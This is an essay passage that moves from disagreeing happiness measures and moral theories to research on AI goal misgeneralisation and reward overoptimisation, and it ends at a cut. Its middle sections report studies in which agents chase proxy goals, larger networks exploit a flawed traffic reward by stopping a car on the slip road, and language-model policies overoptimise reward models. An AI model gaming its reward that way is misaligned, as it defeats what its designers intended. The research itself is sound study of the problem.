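Asking people a second question is enough to show that measures of happiness disagree, whereas biologists needed DNA comparisons to discover many of their disagreements about species. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), the blogger Scott Alexander reports that Scandinavian countries look happiest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask how much positive emotion people feel, and African countries when they ask how meaningful people find their lives.

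Alexander compares a millionaire who has a loving family and spends his days hiking and surfing with a prisoner in chronic pain. Everyone agrees that the millionaire is happier, whichever measure they prefer, so Alexander doesn't conclude that the word "happiness" is empty. He then imagines a child who learns the word from examples like these. She can't learn from them whether happiness is a good opinion of one's life or a lot of good feeling, because the millionaire has both and the prisoner has neither. Two children could learn different concepts and still agree about nearly everyone they meet.

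### What the surveys now show

The rankings have changed since 2018. In the 2026 World Happiness Report, *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) ranks 147 countries by *life evaluation*. Gallup's interviewers ask people to imagine a ladder from the worst possible life for them (0) to the best (10) and say where they stand. They also ask what people felt during much of the previous day, and Gallup's *What Is the World's Emotional Temperature?* lists the leading countries for each answer. The table gives average life evaluations for 2023–2025 and the share of adults who answered yes to the other questions in 2024.

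| Place | Life evaluation | Felt enjoyment | Smiled or laughed a lot | Learned or did something interesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finland (7.8) | Denmark (93%) | Indonesia (92%) | Senegal (82%) |
| 2 | Iceland (7.5) | Paraguay (92%) | Senegal (91%) | Philippines (76%) |
| 3 | Denmark (7.5) | Indonesia (91%) | Laos (90%) | Finland (75%) |
| 4 | Costa Rica (7.4) | Mexico (90%) | Panama (90%) | Guatemala (75%) |
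| 5 | Sweden (7.3) | Guatemala (88%) | Guatemala (89%) | Kenya (74%) |

The Nordic countries still lead by life evaluation, but Latin America now shares the lead in positive emotion with parts of Asia and Africa. Indonesia ranks first for laughter and 87th for life evaluation, while Senegal ranks second and 107th. Colombia ranks 68th by life evaluation and 12th by the World Happiness Report's own measure of positive emotion, according to Infobae's *Esta es la edad en la que las personas son más infelices* (2026). Gallup's ten questions about the previous day don't cover meaning, so they can't be used to test what Alexander wrote about African countries.

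His main example has aged badly. He contrasts Finns, who think well of their lives but feel little positive emotion, with Costa Ricans, who are the other way round. The Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026) records that Costa Rica has climbed from 23rd place in 2023 to fourth. Finland and Indonesia would now make a better pair. Denmark doesn't fit the pattern at all, since it is near the top for both life evaluation and enjoyment. (The order within each of Gallup's top fives is mostly guesswork, because the margin of error is between 2 and 5 percentage points.)

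Alexander also expected each component of happiness to be made up of further components, and the table supports this. Denmark ranks first for enjoyment but isn't in the top five for laughter. Ranking countries by positive emotion therefore requires choosing which feelings to average. Helliwell and colleagues use enjoyment, laughter and learning something interesting. Gallup's index also includes feeling rested and being treated with respect, and Paraguay and Panama ranked highest on it in 2023, according to Spectrum News 13's *Global feelings of positivity return to prepandemic levels, Gallup says* (2024).

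People can also have good and bad feelings on the same day. In Senegal, 91 percent of adults said they had smiled or laughed a lot the day before, and 61 percent said they had been in physical pain for much of it, so at least half reported both. Gallup's *State of the World's Emotional Health 2026* (2026) warns that positive emotions can persist alongside considerable distress.

Helliwell and colleagues use "happiness" to mean life evaluation. They argue that it is more stable than emotion, varies more between countries and better reflects people's circumstances, whereas emotions depend heavily on the day's events. These are good reasons to prefer the measure, like those physicists had for preferring rest mass, but they don't show that the ordinary word meant life evaluation all along. Helliwell and colleagues also refuse to rank countries by an index of income, health and other factors,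 because any index would reflect their own judgement about what to include, and they would rather rely on the judgement of respondents. But respondents only rated their lives and didn't choose the ladder question over the one about laughter.

### How often correlated measures disagree

Alexander took his statistics from Gregory Lewis's earlier post, *Why the tails come apart* (2014). Lewis asked why the fastest servers in tennis are not the best players, even though good players serve fast. Serving that fast might have a hidden drawback, such as neglecting the rest of one's game. Lewis thinks such drawbacks are common, but he doubts that they explain a pattern that appears almost everywhere.

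His own explanation relies on how many people there are at each level of intelligence. Suppose that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and that the two are unrelated. If ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, around 500 are 3 standard deviations above. About eleven of those 500 should be at least 2 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, but probably none of the ten will be. So the richest person will probably come from the larger group and won't be the most intelligent.

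The same reasoning applies to life evaluation and positive emotion if they go together imperfectly. Suppose that their scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. If we pick two people at random, the measures rank them in opposite orders with probability

$$\frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi}.$$

This follows from plotting the difference between the two people on one measure against their difference on the other. After a suitable rescaling, the plotted point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre of a circle. One line through the centre separates the points where the first person has the higher life evaluation from the rest, and another does the same for positive emotion. The measures disagree in two opposite wedges between the lines, each with an angle of $\arccos\rho$, which together fill a fraction $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$ of the circle.

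The measures disagree on 33 percent of random pairs of people at a correlation of 0.5, 14 percent at 0.9 and 4.5 percent at 0.99. Alexander suggests that two people might agree on 99.9 percent of questions about happiness and so never notice that their concepts differ. Agreeing on 99.9 percent of random pairs would take a correlation of about 0.999995, which surely no two survey questions reach. He may still be right about everyday conversation, because people usually compare cases like the millionaire and the prisoner rather than random pairs.

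Disagreement is also less common when both people care about both measures. Suppose the measures have a correlation of 0.5, and one person gives life evaluation twice as much weight as positive emotion while another does the reverse. Their overall scores then have a correlation of about 0.93, and they disagree about 12 percent of random pairs, compared with 33 percent if each used only one measure. Alexander considers whether a line of best fit through the data would give the objectively correct weights, but points out that this works only if both measures are quantifiable and equally important. The two people disagree partly about whether the measures are equally important.

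Someone who scores $z$ standard deviations above average on one measure scores $\rho z$ above average on the other, on average. At a correlation of 0.5, people 4 standard deviations above average in life evaluation are typically only 2 above in positive emotion. (Lewis calls this 0.5 the "R-square" and says that it accounts for half the variance. It is the correlation, and it accounts for a quarter.)

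Life evaluation and positive emotion agree very well that an extreme case ranks above an ordinary one, but each is an unreliable guide to how the other ranks extreme cases, so it is slightly misleading to say that they diverge at the extremes. At the same correlation of 0.5, suppose one person is 4 standard deviations above average in life evaluation and another is exactly average. There is a 95 percent chance that positive emotion ranks them in the same order. If the second person is instead 3 standard deviations above average, the chance falls to 66 percent. Searching a long list for the happiest life requires ranking extreme cases against each other.

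The longer the list, the less likely it is that one person comes top on both measures. If the measures have a joint normal distribution with any correlation below 1, this chance falls towards zero as the list grows. Srivastava (1967) gives the condition for the extremes of two measures to become independent. Roughly, the probability that a person is extreme on both measures has to shrink faster than one over the length of the list, and the joint normal distribution meets this condition.

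If two measures have a correlation of 0.25, the chance that the same item ranks first on both is 58 percent on a list of two, 18 percent on a list of ten and 11 percent on a list of twenty. For unrelated measures, the chances are 50, 10 and 5 percent. On a list of 147 countries, the correlation has to be about 0.92 for the chance to reach 50 percent. If two measures rank different countries first, that is therefore weak evidence that the measures have little to do with each other.

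The person who scores highest on one measure usually also scores high on the other. If life evaluation and positive emotion have a correlation of 0.9, the person with the highest life evaluation among a million scores nearly 5 standard deviations above average on that measure and about 4.4 above average on positive emotion. Only about six people in a million score higher on positive emotion. Choosing by the wrong measure would therefore miss the happiest person but still find a very happy one.

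### When the extremes occur together

The result about double winners doesn't hold for every distribution. One of Lewis's readers simulated a factor with a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces values far larger than the rest, and added ordinary random noise to get the outcome. The largest values of the factor then predicted the largest outcomes very well, because the gaps between them were much wider than the noise. Another reader gave the example of financial markets, where different sectors move more or less independently in ordinary times but crash together.

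The top twenty countries by life evaluation are all within one point of each other, but Afghanistan, in last place, scores 1.4, almost two points below the next country. Measures of happiness may still agree somewhat at this miserable extreme, because a war or a famine can worsen all of them at once. Sierra Leone, second from last in life evaluation, has the lowest share of people reporting enjoyment in Gallup's figures and the highest shares reporting worry and physical pain.

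The evidence is mixed, since Malawi, Zimbabwe and Botswana rank just above Sierra Leone in life evaluation but appear on none of Gallup's lists of the five worst countries. If the pattern does hold, the choice of measure would matter little to an aid agency looking for the unhappiest people but a lot to a researcher looking for the happiest.

### From happiness to moral theories

Alexander uses happiness to introduce a claim about morality. Familiar moral theories agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad, partly because people only take a theory seriously if it fits such cases. But he thinks the theories lead to very different conclusions when taken to extremes. Utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total happiness, would lead to a universe filled with rats on heroin. His version of religious morality would lead to everybody singing hymns forever inside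 giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Deontology, the view that acts should be judged by rules, would lead to everyone being a libertarian. These are caricatures that few defenders of the theories would accept, but his point doesn't depend on the details.

He then doubts whether correlated measures are the right comparison. Somebody with a very strong grip also has fairly strong arms, but a universe of drugged rats is an abomination by religious standards. No positive correlation between normal variables produces this, since $\rho z$ keeps rising with $z$. For the best outcome under one theory to be among the worst under another, the relation between the two theories has to reverse somewhere beyond the familiar cases.

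Alexander then switches from the correlation to an analogy with the San Francisco Bay Area's train map. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, passengers can take any line because they all follow the same route. After West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Some people have learned that morality means following the Red Line and others the Green Line, but so far both groups have travelled the same route.

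This comparison is more worrying than the one with survey measures, for a reason Alexander doesn't spell out. The two lines agree perfectly on the shared track, so nothing there shows how far apart they will end up or how soon they will divide. With the survey measures, researchers can estimate the correlation between life evaluation and positive emotion from ordinary lives, and use it to predict roughly how much they would lose by maximising only one.

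New abilities can make the cases where these measures disagree easier to reach. Alexander says utilitarianism works fine as long as creating and destroying people is hard. If it became easy, utilitarians would have to choose between a version that favours creating as many happy people as possible and one that opposes creating people at all. He finds both awful, and thinks this is because his own morality combines all the competing interpretations, so following any one of them to its extreme violates part of it.

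One reader objected that someone with no single moral system should be indifferent between the two versions, and asked where the disgust came from. Another replied that people immediately approve or disapprove of things, and form moral judgements by reflecting on those reactions. A person can react strongly to both versions and still have no settled judgement about which is better.

The same reader pointed out that being unable to compare two options doesn't make them equally good. He might be unable to say whether a world containing both happy and miserable people is better than an empty one, but he would readily prefer a world with a higher proportion of happy people to a similar one with a lower proportion. So some choices far from ordinary life are still easy, because every line ranks the options in the same order.

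### One correct line, or no further travel

Alexander says his problem arises only for people who, like him, think ethics depends on our own conception of morality. *Ethical naturalists*, who hold that moral facts are part of the natural world and don't depend on what anyone thinks, can reply that one line is correct. On their view, if that line leads to Richmond, we should go there, and our horror on arrival would be a mistake.

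That reply settles what we ought to do but not how we could know it. If all our moral experience comes from cases where the interpretations agree, it fits the wrong interpretation as well as the right one. Naturalists can answer that moral evidence could come from sources other than verdicts on familiar cases. Chemists learned that diamond and charcoal are made of the same element by burning both and finding that they gave off the same gas. Somebody might similarly discover what goodness consists in before we reach cases where the interpretations disagree. This seems possible, but no such discovery has won general agreement. The history of "mass" suggests a further difficulty, since Newtonians could not have learned which mass they meant by examining familiar objects more closely.

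Another reader proposed staying in the region where interpretations agree. Asked to choose between two repugnant extremes, he declines and says the only good response is to get out of such situations. On his view, a moral code works only in certain kinds of world, so anyone who proposes one should also describe those worlds and explain how to stay in them. He would extend the region of agreement slowly, by adding to the moral code and revising it, as people have always done.

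This advice is sensible, but people often end up in situations where moral theories disagree without deciding to. Doctors introduced ventilators to save patients, and only afterwards had to ask whether some of those patients were dead. A third reader argued that technology has been making moral theories diverge since about 1800, and gave as examples questions about methadone and factory farming, which nobody faced a few centuries ago. He thinks conventional morality still works well among friends and colleagues, but that questions like these need new tools.

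A more formal version of caution would allow some change. One reader suggested taking a set of moral theories, scaling their scores so that they roughly agree on familiar cases, and choosing the action whose lowest expected score under any of the theories is highest. Suppose staying put scores 1 under both the Red and Green theories, a modest reform scores 3 under Red and 2 under Green, and Richmond scores 20 under Red but −10 under Green. Under this rule, the reform is the best choice because its lowest score is 2, compared with 1 for staying put and −10 for Richmond.

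The reader was wrong to think that this guarantees a result no worse than the familiar world, because the rule uses only expected scores. Suppose Warm Springs scores −10 under Red and 20 under Green. A coin toss between Richmond and Warm Springs then has an expected score of 5 under both theories, which beats the reform, even though each possible outcome scores −10 under one of the theories. Judging each action by its worst possible outcome would rule out the coin toss, but it would also rule out the reform if there were any chance that it led to Richmond.

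## Learned systems: several goals that fit the same training

Researchers can train an AI system in situations where two goals call for the same behaviour, then move it to situations where the goals conflict and see which goal its behaviour fits. Nobody can run a comparable experiment on a child, because it would mean raising her twice and changing only the examples from which she learns the word "happiness".

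In these experiments, a goal is a description of behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, treat a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the system does well at that goal without further tuning. Under this definition, the system doesn't have to represent the goal or want anything, and the same behaviour can be consistent with several goals.

### A coin at the end of every level

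The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how AI agents cope with new levels. A character starts on the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The designers varied the levels widely but always put the coin on the far right, so getting the coin and going right went together, like the colour and shape of rubes.

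Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 of these levels by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions and those that lead to reward become more likely. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. All ten training runs, each with a different random seed, gave this result. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation* and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

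An agent that always runs right will often hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how often, using 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, and a program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50 percent. They think the trained agent did better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and not get stuck. That may not be the full explanation, because Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

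When the coin lay in a random place in 2 percent of the training levels, agents ran past it far less often in the test. One reader of the results put the reduction at about two thirds. Randomizing the coin's position in more of the training levels reduced the failures further.

Exceptions had less effect in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. Agents trained with the cheese always in that corner went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese at a random spot in a region around the corner, and these agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large. An exception probably teaches little if the cheese is still close to the corner, because an agent that heads for the corner ends up near the cheese anyway.

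Moving the coin, like the white cat example, puts the system outside the agreement region but leaves the region itself unchanged. Most experiments of this kind change only the situations the system faces, not the distinctions it can draw, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a refinement divides an old state.

The CoinRun agents may never have learned to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. The team checked which parts of the image most affected the network's estimate of future reward. The end wall seemed to matter more than the coin, but the coin may have mattered too, so the result is inconclusive. To test refinement more directly, researchers could train a robot to sort objects through a black-and-white camera, then give it a colour camera and the same objects, and see whether its sorting rule comes to depend on colour.

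### Which goal training produces

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. A person who has seen only pure rubes faces the same choice between colour and shape when she sees a red egg. Neither answer is a mistake, because nothing in training favoured one over the other.

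In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the work, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) suggest that training tends to produce goals that are simpler than the intended one, earn reward more often or are easier to predict. The CoinRun agent may have learned to go right because doing so takes only simple movements. This resembles the preference for natural interpretations, except that simplicity here depends on how readily a particular network learns each rule. So a designer has no reason to expect the network to learn "get the coin" just because she thinks it is the simplest description of the game.

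Even a single system can learn two interpretations of its goal. The CoinRun agents had an *actor*, which chose the moves, and a *critic*, which estimated future reward to help train the actor. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to expect reward at a particular location, and that both fitted every training level.

Language models can infer the wrong goal from the examples in a prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for two unknown values and then evaluates an expression. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well, but when there were none it asked needless questions such as "What's 6?" The examples fitted two goals, "ask for what you need" and "ask at least once". The prompt also told the model to give the answer when all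 the values were known, which should have ruled out the second goal. Gopher is very old by current standards, so the result is weak evidence of how often newer models fail this way.

Another of their agents kept pursuing the wrong goal despite clear evidence against it. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong order, the agent kept following and losing points, although it could observe the losses. Turning the agent's view upside down did less harm, because the agent just got stuck.

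Which interpretation a system learns can also depend on chance. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual tests but behave differently in use. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. The standard deviation of the classifiers' accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images but about 2.4 points on pixelated ones.

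Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with an infection rate $\beta$ and a recovery rate $\gamma$. While almost everybody can still catch the disease, cases grow at the rate $\beta-\gamma$, so early data reveal only the difference between the two rates. If cases grow by about 10 percent a day, daily rates of 0.3 and 0.2 fit as well as 0.15 and 0.05. But the largest share of people infected at once is

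$$1-\frac{1+\ln R}{R},\qquad R=\frac{\beta}{\gamma},$$

which is 6 percent for the first pair and 30 percent for the second. A health service that planned for the first could have a fifth of the beds it needed.

Comparing several training runs would reveal the ambiguity in D'Amour's classifiers but not the one in CoinRun, where all ten runs produced agents that ran to the right. A training procedure that strongly favours one interpretation will give the same result across runs, whether or not that interpretation is the intended one.

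### Training systems to disagree

One remedy is to make the candidates disagree on purpose. In *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2023), Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn train one network with several outputs, each of which acts as a separate classifier. All the classifiers must fit the labelled data, but training also penalises *mutual information* (how much one classifier's prediction reveals about another's) on a second, unlabelled set of data. A few extra labels then show which classifier to keep.

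For example, suppose the unlabelled data contain equal numbers of red cubes, red eggs, blue cubes and blue eggs. Two classifiers that both go by colour share one bit of information about each object, while one that goes by colour and one that goes by shape share none. The penalty therefore favours learning both rules. Two classifiers that always contradict each other also share one bit, so the penalty favours unrelated answers over opposite ones. If the unlabelled data contained only red cubes and blue eggs, any two classifiers that fitted the labels would share one bit, and the penalty could not separate colour from shape.

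Armstrong and colleagues used a related approach on CoinRun. Their agent explored 50 levels without reward, with the coin placed at random, and saved images from the first 50 steps. An algorithm compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. One version of the agent maximised the average of the two. In another version, a person could look at one typical image for each candidate and choose the coin.

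| Agent | Test levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Average of the two candidate goals | 65.42% |
| Coin chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The paper describes the last result as a more than fourfold improvement over ordinary training, but that figure compares how far each agent beat the random one (16.2 points against 3.6). The agent got the coin in about 13 more levels out of every hundred than the ordinarily trained one. The result is hard for others to check because the algorithm is proprietary and the paper comes from the company behind it. The experiment does show how little help an agent may need once somebody has found the right question. The person could answer it at once because she knew what the game was about. The justices in *Olmstead* also had the two candidate readings in front of them, but they split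 five to four.

Disagreement can also serve as a warning while a system is learning. Developers often train a language model with a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. Several reward models can fit the same human ratings and still differ about answers unlike the rated ones. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when optimisation pushes answers in that direction. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its ratings. When they generated many answers and kept the one that a small model scored highest, the change in the large model's score roughly followed

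$$d\,(a-b\,d),$$

where $d$ measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the original ones, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. The score rises until $d=a/2b$ and then falls, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. The small model's own score keeps rising, so it gives no sign of trouble.

Thomas Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and judged each answer by the lowest score from any of them. This is close to the cautious rule that one of Alexander's readers proposed for moral theories. Using the lowest score nearly eliminated the decline when they selected the best of many answers. In *Helping or Herding?*, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic. They found that reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary comparisons could score optimised answers very differently,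 so using several did help, especially when the models had been pretrained separately and not just fine-tuned separately. But sometimes all the reward models made the same mistake, and then even the lowest score was too high.

### Seeking out the levels where the goals differ

Developers could instead look for situations where the goals differ and train on more of them. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) first show why ordinary training can miss these situations. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the unintended goal perfectly there and still score more than some amount $C$ below the best possible score on the intended goal.

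Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a share $\alpha$ of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the unintended goal loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If training stops once an agent's average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, it can stop at this agent whenever $\alpha\le\varepsilon$. In use, where a share $\beta$ of levels are distinguishing, the agent can lose more than $\beta C$ on average. For example, if 1 percent of training levels are distinguishing, the agent loses at most 1 percent of the maximum score in training, so training may stop at this agent. If 90 percent of levels are distinguishing in use and $C$ is one half, the same agent can lose more than 45 percent of the maximum score. This shows only that the failure is possible; whether it happens depends on which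 goals the network learns most readily.

Their alternative trains the agent to minimise its largest *regret*, the gap between its score on a level and the best possible score there. An imaginary adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is largest. The agent can see the whole level, so a perfect agent would have no regret anywhere. Any agent within $\varepsilon$ of this ideal scores at most $\varepsilon$ below the best possible on every level, however common the distinguishing levels are in use.

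Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three kinds of maze. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 and then tested the agents on distinguishing levels. With ordinary training, the share needed to avoid the failure differed about tenfold between kinds of maze.

| Maze | Intended goal | Unintended goal | Share needed with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
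| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the top left corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |

The 2 percent that helped so much in CoinRun would have been too little in two of these mazes, which are simpler than almost any practical task, so it is not a general rule.

The researchers approximated the adversary with methods that store the levels where the agent's regret seems largest and replay them. In the first maze, all these methods worked when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced method also edited stored levels to produce similar ones, and received the best possible score for each level from a separate program. It worked well in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels the researchers tried.

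A developer won't usually have a program that calculates the best possible score. Without one, the methods had to estimate it using the highest score an agent had achieved so far on the level. This worked badly for keys and chests. Agents rarely achieved a high score by chance on levels with many keys and few chests, so even a poor agent seemed to have little regret there. The editing method then did worse than ordinary training. If no training level is distinguishing, replay cannot help, and editing can help only if the edits can create such levels.

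The reward must also be correct on the distinguishing levels. This is easy when the goal is cheese, because anyone can see whether the mouse has reached it. It would have been much harder for doctors deciding whether the word "dead" applied to a patient whose brain had stopped working except for the hypothalamus. Finding more such patients would not have helped them decide. The method is useful for teaching an agent an interpretation that somebody has already chosen, but it doesn't help anyone choose one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in unusual cases, and suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain there.

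### What changes as agents become more capable

An agent can leave the region where its goals agree by getting better at its task. Shah and colleagues placed an agent in a small world where it earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. The agent learned continually, and the world was never reset. At first it was so bad at chopping that any improvement earned more reward, so "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" required the same changes. Then it became good enough to cut down nearly all the trees, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers stopped trees from growing back once all of them were gone, the agent drove them extinct before it could learn to leave some.

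The agent could now bring about more states, although nobody had moved a coin or given it a better view of the trees. The same thing happened in a world where an agent collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Shah and colleagues trained it in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, so it collected fewer apples. Agents trained in episodes of 100 steps had seen worlds without monsters and did not have this problem.

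These experiments follow agents as they learn, so they don't isolate the effect of a larger network. Koch and colleagues suggest that larger networks could be safer when the intended reward is hard to predict, because they can model that reward better. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt compared agents of different capability more directly by keeping a flawed reward fixed and varying the size of the network, the length of training and how finely the agent could perceive and act. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on what the designers wanted.

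In one of their simulations, an agent controlled a car that was trying to join a motorway and was rewarded for the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks let the car merge, but larger ones learned to stop it on the slip road because merging slowed down everyone else. If nine cars are travelling at 100 km/h and a tenth joins, slowing them all to 85, the average is 85. If the tenth never moves, the average is 90. "Fast traffic" could mean a high average speed or short journeys, and the two readings agreed about everything the smaller networks had learned to do. Unlike in CoinRun, the reward itself favoured the unwanted behaviour, so the designers had overlooked the ambiguity before training began.

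Size did not have the same effect on language models in experiments by Gao and his colleagues, who optimised a smaller and a larger model against the same reward model. The larger one gained less, perhaps because its answers were already better, but overoptimisation did not lower its true score any more than the smaller one's. A larger network seems to get a worse true score when it can find a strategy that smaller ones miss, as it did on the slip road. How often that happens probably depends on the task as much as on the network.

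## Does the region only ever shrink, and how fast?

The agreement region can grow as well as shrink. When taxonomists learned more about redpolls, two definitions of a species came to agree about them again. Nothing about the networks that learned to stop on the slip road suggests that further training would make the two readings of "fast traffic" agree again. A short proof shows what has to change before the region can grow.

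### Disputes that survive refinement

Suppose an agent has several interpretations of its goal over a set of states $S$, and then refines its model to a finer set $T$. As before, $q$ maps each new state to the old state it came from. Suppose also that every interpretation carries over unchanged, so an interpretation $V$ gives each new state $t$ the score $V(q(t))$.

If the interpretations disagreed about an old state $s$, at least two of them, $V_1$ and $V_2$, gave it scores more than $\varepsilon$ apart. For any new state $t$ that came from $s$,

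$$|V_1(q(t))-V_2(q(t))|=|V_1(s)-V_2(s)|>\varepsilon,$$

so they disagree about $t$ as well. The refinement may also make new interpretations available, but adding one to the collection can't reconcile two that already disagree. Every agreed state on old ground therefore came from an old state that was already agreed, and the region there can only stay the same or shrink.

For example, an agent that sees colour and texture can't settle whether a smooth blue object is a rube. If it learns to see shape, it can divide these objects into smooth blue cubes and smooth blue eggs, but the colour rule and the texture rule still disagree about both.

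The proof applies only to states that the old model covered. The interpretations may happen to agree about all the other states, in which case the region gains those states, even though it gains none that the old model covered.

### How disputes end

The proof assumes that no interpretation drops out, but people often discard interpretations. In *Katz* the Supreme Court dropped the trespass doctrine, which left the privacy reading as the only one for wiretaps. Particle physicists dropped relativistic mass by convention. Evidence about what a goal was for can also rule out an interpretation. An interpretation can also drop out because it becomes awkward to state, as "cube" did for the agent that thinks in colours and matches. In that case the region grows even though nobody has learned anything about the goal.

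Disputed states can also turn out to be impossible. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) studies how people should revise their beliefs when they discover possibilities they had never considered. One example is a torch that moves forward while it shines. Newton's mechanics implies that its light should travel faster than light from a torch at rest. An engineer who had to build a detector for "light at its normal speed" might therefore have asked whether that meant speed relative to the torch or to the detector. Physicists later found that the two speeds are always equal in a vacuum, so the case where they differ can't arise. Something similar happened with the redpolls, once DNA had ruled out separate lines of descent.

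Ruling out disputed states raises the share of the remaining probability on which the interpretations agree. If they agree on 60 percent of the probability and half of the disputed 40 percent proves impossible, the agreed share rises to 60 out of 80, or 75 percent.

In Karni and Vierø's original model, discovering a new outcome never makes an old state impossible. In a later version by Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), it can. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) also lets an agent become aware of new distinctions and rule out old possibilities in the same step. A single discovery can therefore shrink the agreement region in one place and enlarge its share of what remains possible.

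### Two masses that stayed together

If two features always have the same value, states in which they differ never occur. The best-tested example is *inertial mass*, which measures how hard a body is to accelerate, and *gravitational mass*, which measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. Newton's laws of motion don't require the two to be equal. If one sack of flour were heaviest on a scale and another were hardest to move, an instruction to buy the sack with the most mass would be ambiguous.

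Nobody has ever found two such sacks. A body in free fall accelerates in proportion to its gravitational mass divided by its inertial mass, so if that ratio varied between materials, some materials would fall faster than others. Physicists express the difference between two bodies A and B as

$$\eta=2\,\frac{a_A-a_B}{a_A+a_B}\approx\left(\frac{m_g}{m_i}\right)_A-\left(\frac{m_g}{m_i}\right)_B,$$

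where $a$ is a body's acceleration, $m_g$ its gravitational mass and $m_i$ its inertial mass.

*MICROSCOPE mission* (Touboul, Métris and colleagues, 2022) measured this ratio aboard a satellite for two hollow cylinders, one of platinum alloy and the other of titanium alloy. They fell around the Earth, one inside the other. Electrostatic forces held them in position, so if one had fallen faster, it would have needed a stronger force to hold it there. The mission lasted two and a half years and yielded about five months of usable free-fall data. For a third of that, the team used a pair of platinum cylinders as a control.

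*Result of the MICROSCOPE weak equivalence principle test* reports $\eta=-1.5\times10^{-15}$, with a statistical uncertainty of $2.3\times10^{-15}$ and a systematic uncertainty of $1.5\times10^{-15}$, which is consistent with zero. It combines the two uncertainties into $2.7\times10^{-15}$, which amounts to about 3 billionths of a gram for a tonne of each metal.

Loránd Eötvös and his colleagues had earlier tested the equality of inertial and gravitational mass to 5 parts in a billion. Later tests have been up to almost two million times more precise and have found no difference. A test with a tolerance of $2.7\times10^{-15}$ would detect the difference between rest mass and relativistic mass even for a car travelling at 80 km/h.

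No experiment can show that inertial and gravitational mass are exactly equal, and this one compared only two materials. Einstein made their equality a principle of general relativity, but physicists don't know how to reconcile that theory with quantum mechanics. Some proposed theories include very light particles that would pull on different materials slightly differently, which is one reason Touboul and colleagues wanted a better test. If somebody found a difference, physicists could say that the two masses differ, or that they are equal and a new force is acting. The instruction about the flour would be unaffected in either case, because no grocer's scale is precise enough to detect the difference.

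### A larger share without a settled dispute

The share of agreed states can rise even when every dispute remains. Suppose a model has two states, one agreed and one disputed. If a refinement splits the agreed state into nine agreed states and leaves the disputed one unchanged, the agreed share rises from 50 percent to 90 percent.

Weighting states by probability prevents this, provided that the nine parts together are as probable as the state they came from. Karni and Vierø's rule ensures that they are. In their model, a state specifies what each available act would lead to, so two acts with two possible outcomes give four states. Discovering a third outcome raises the number to nine and leaves the original four intact. Discovering a third act raises it to eight, and each old state becomes a pair of new ones. In both cases, they argue, the relative probabilities of the old states should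 stay the same:

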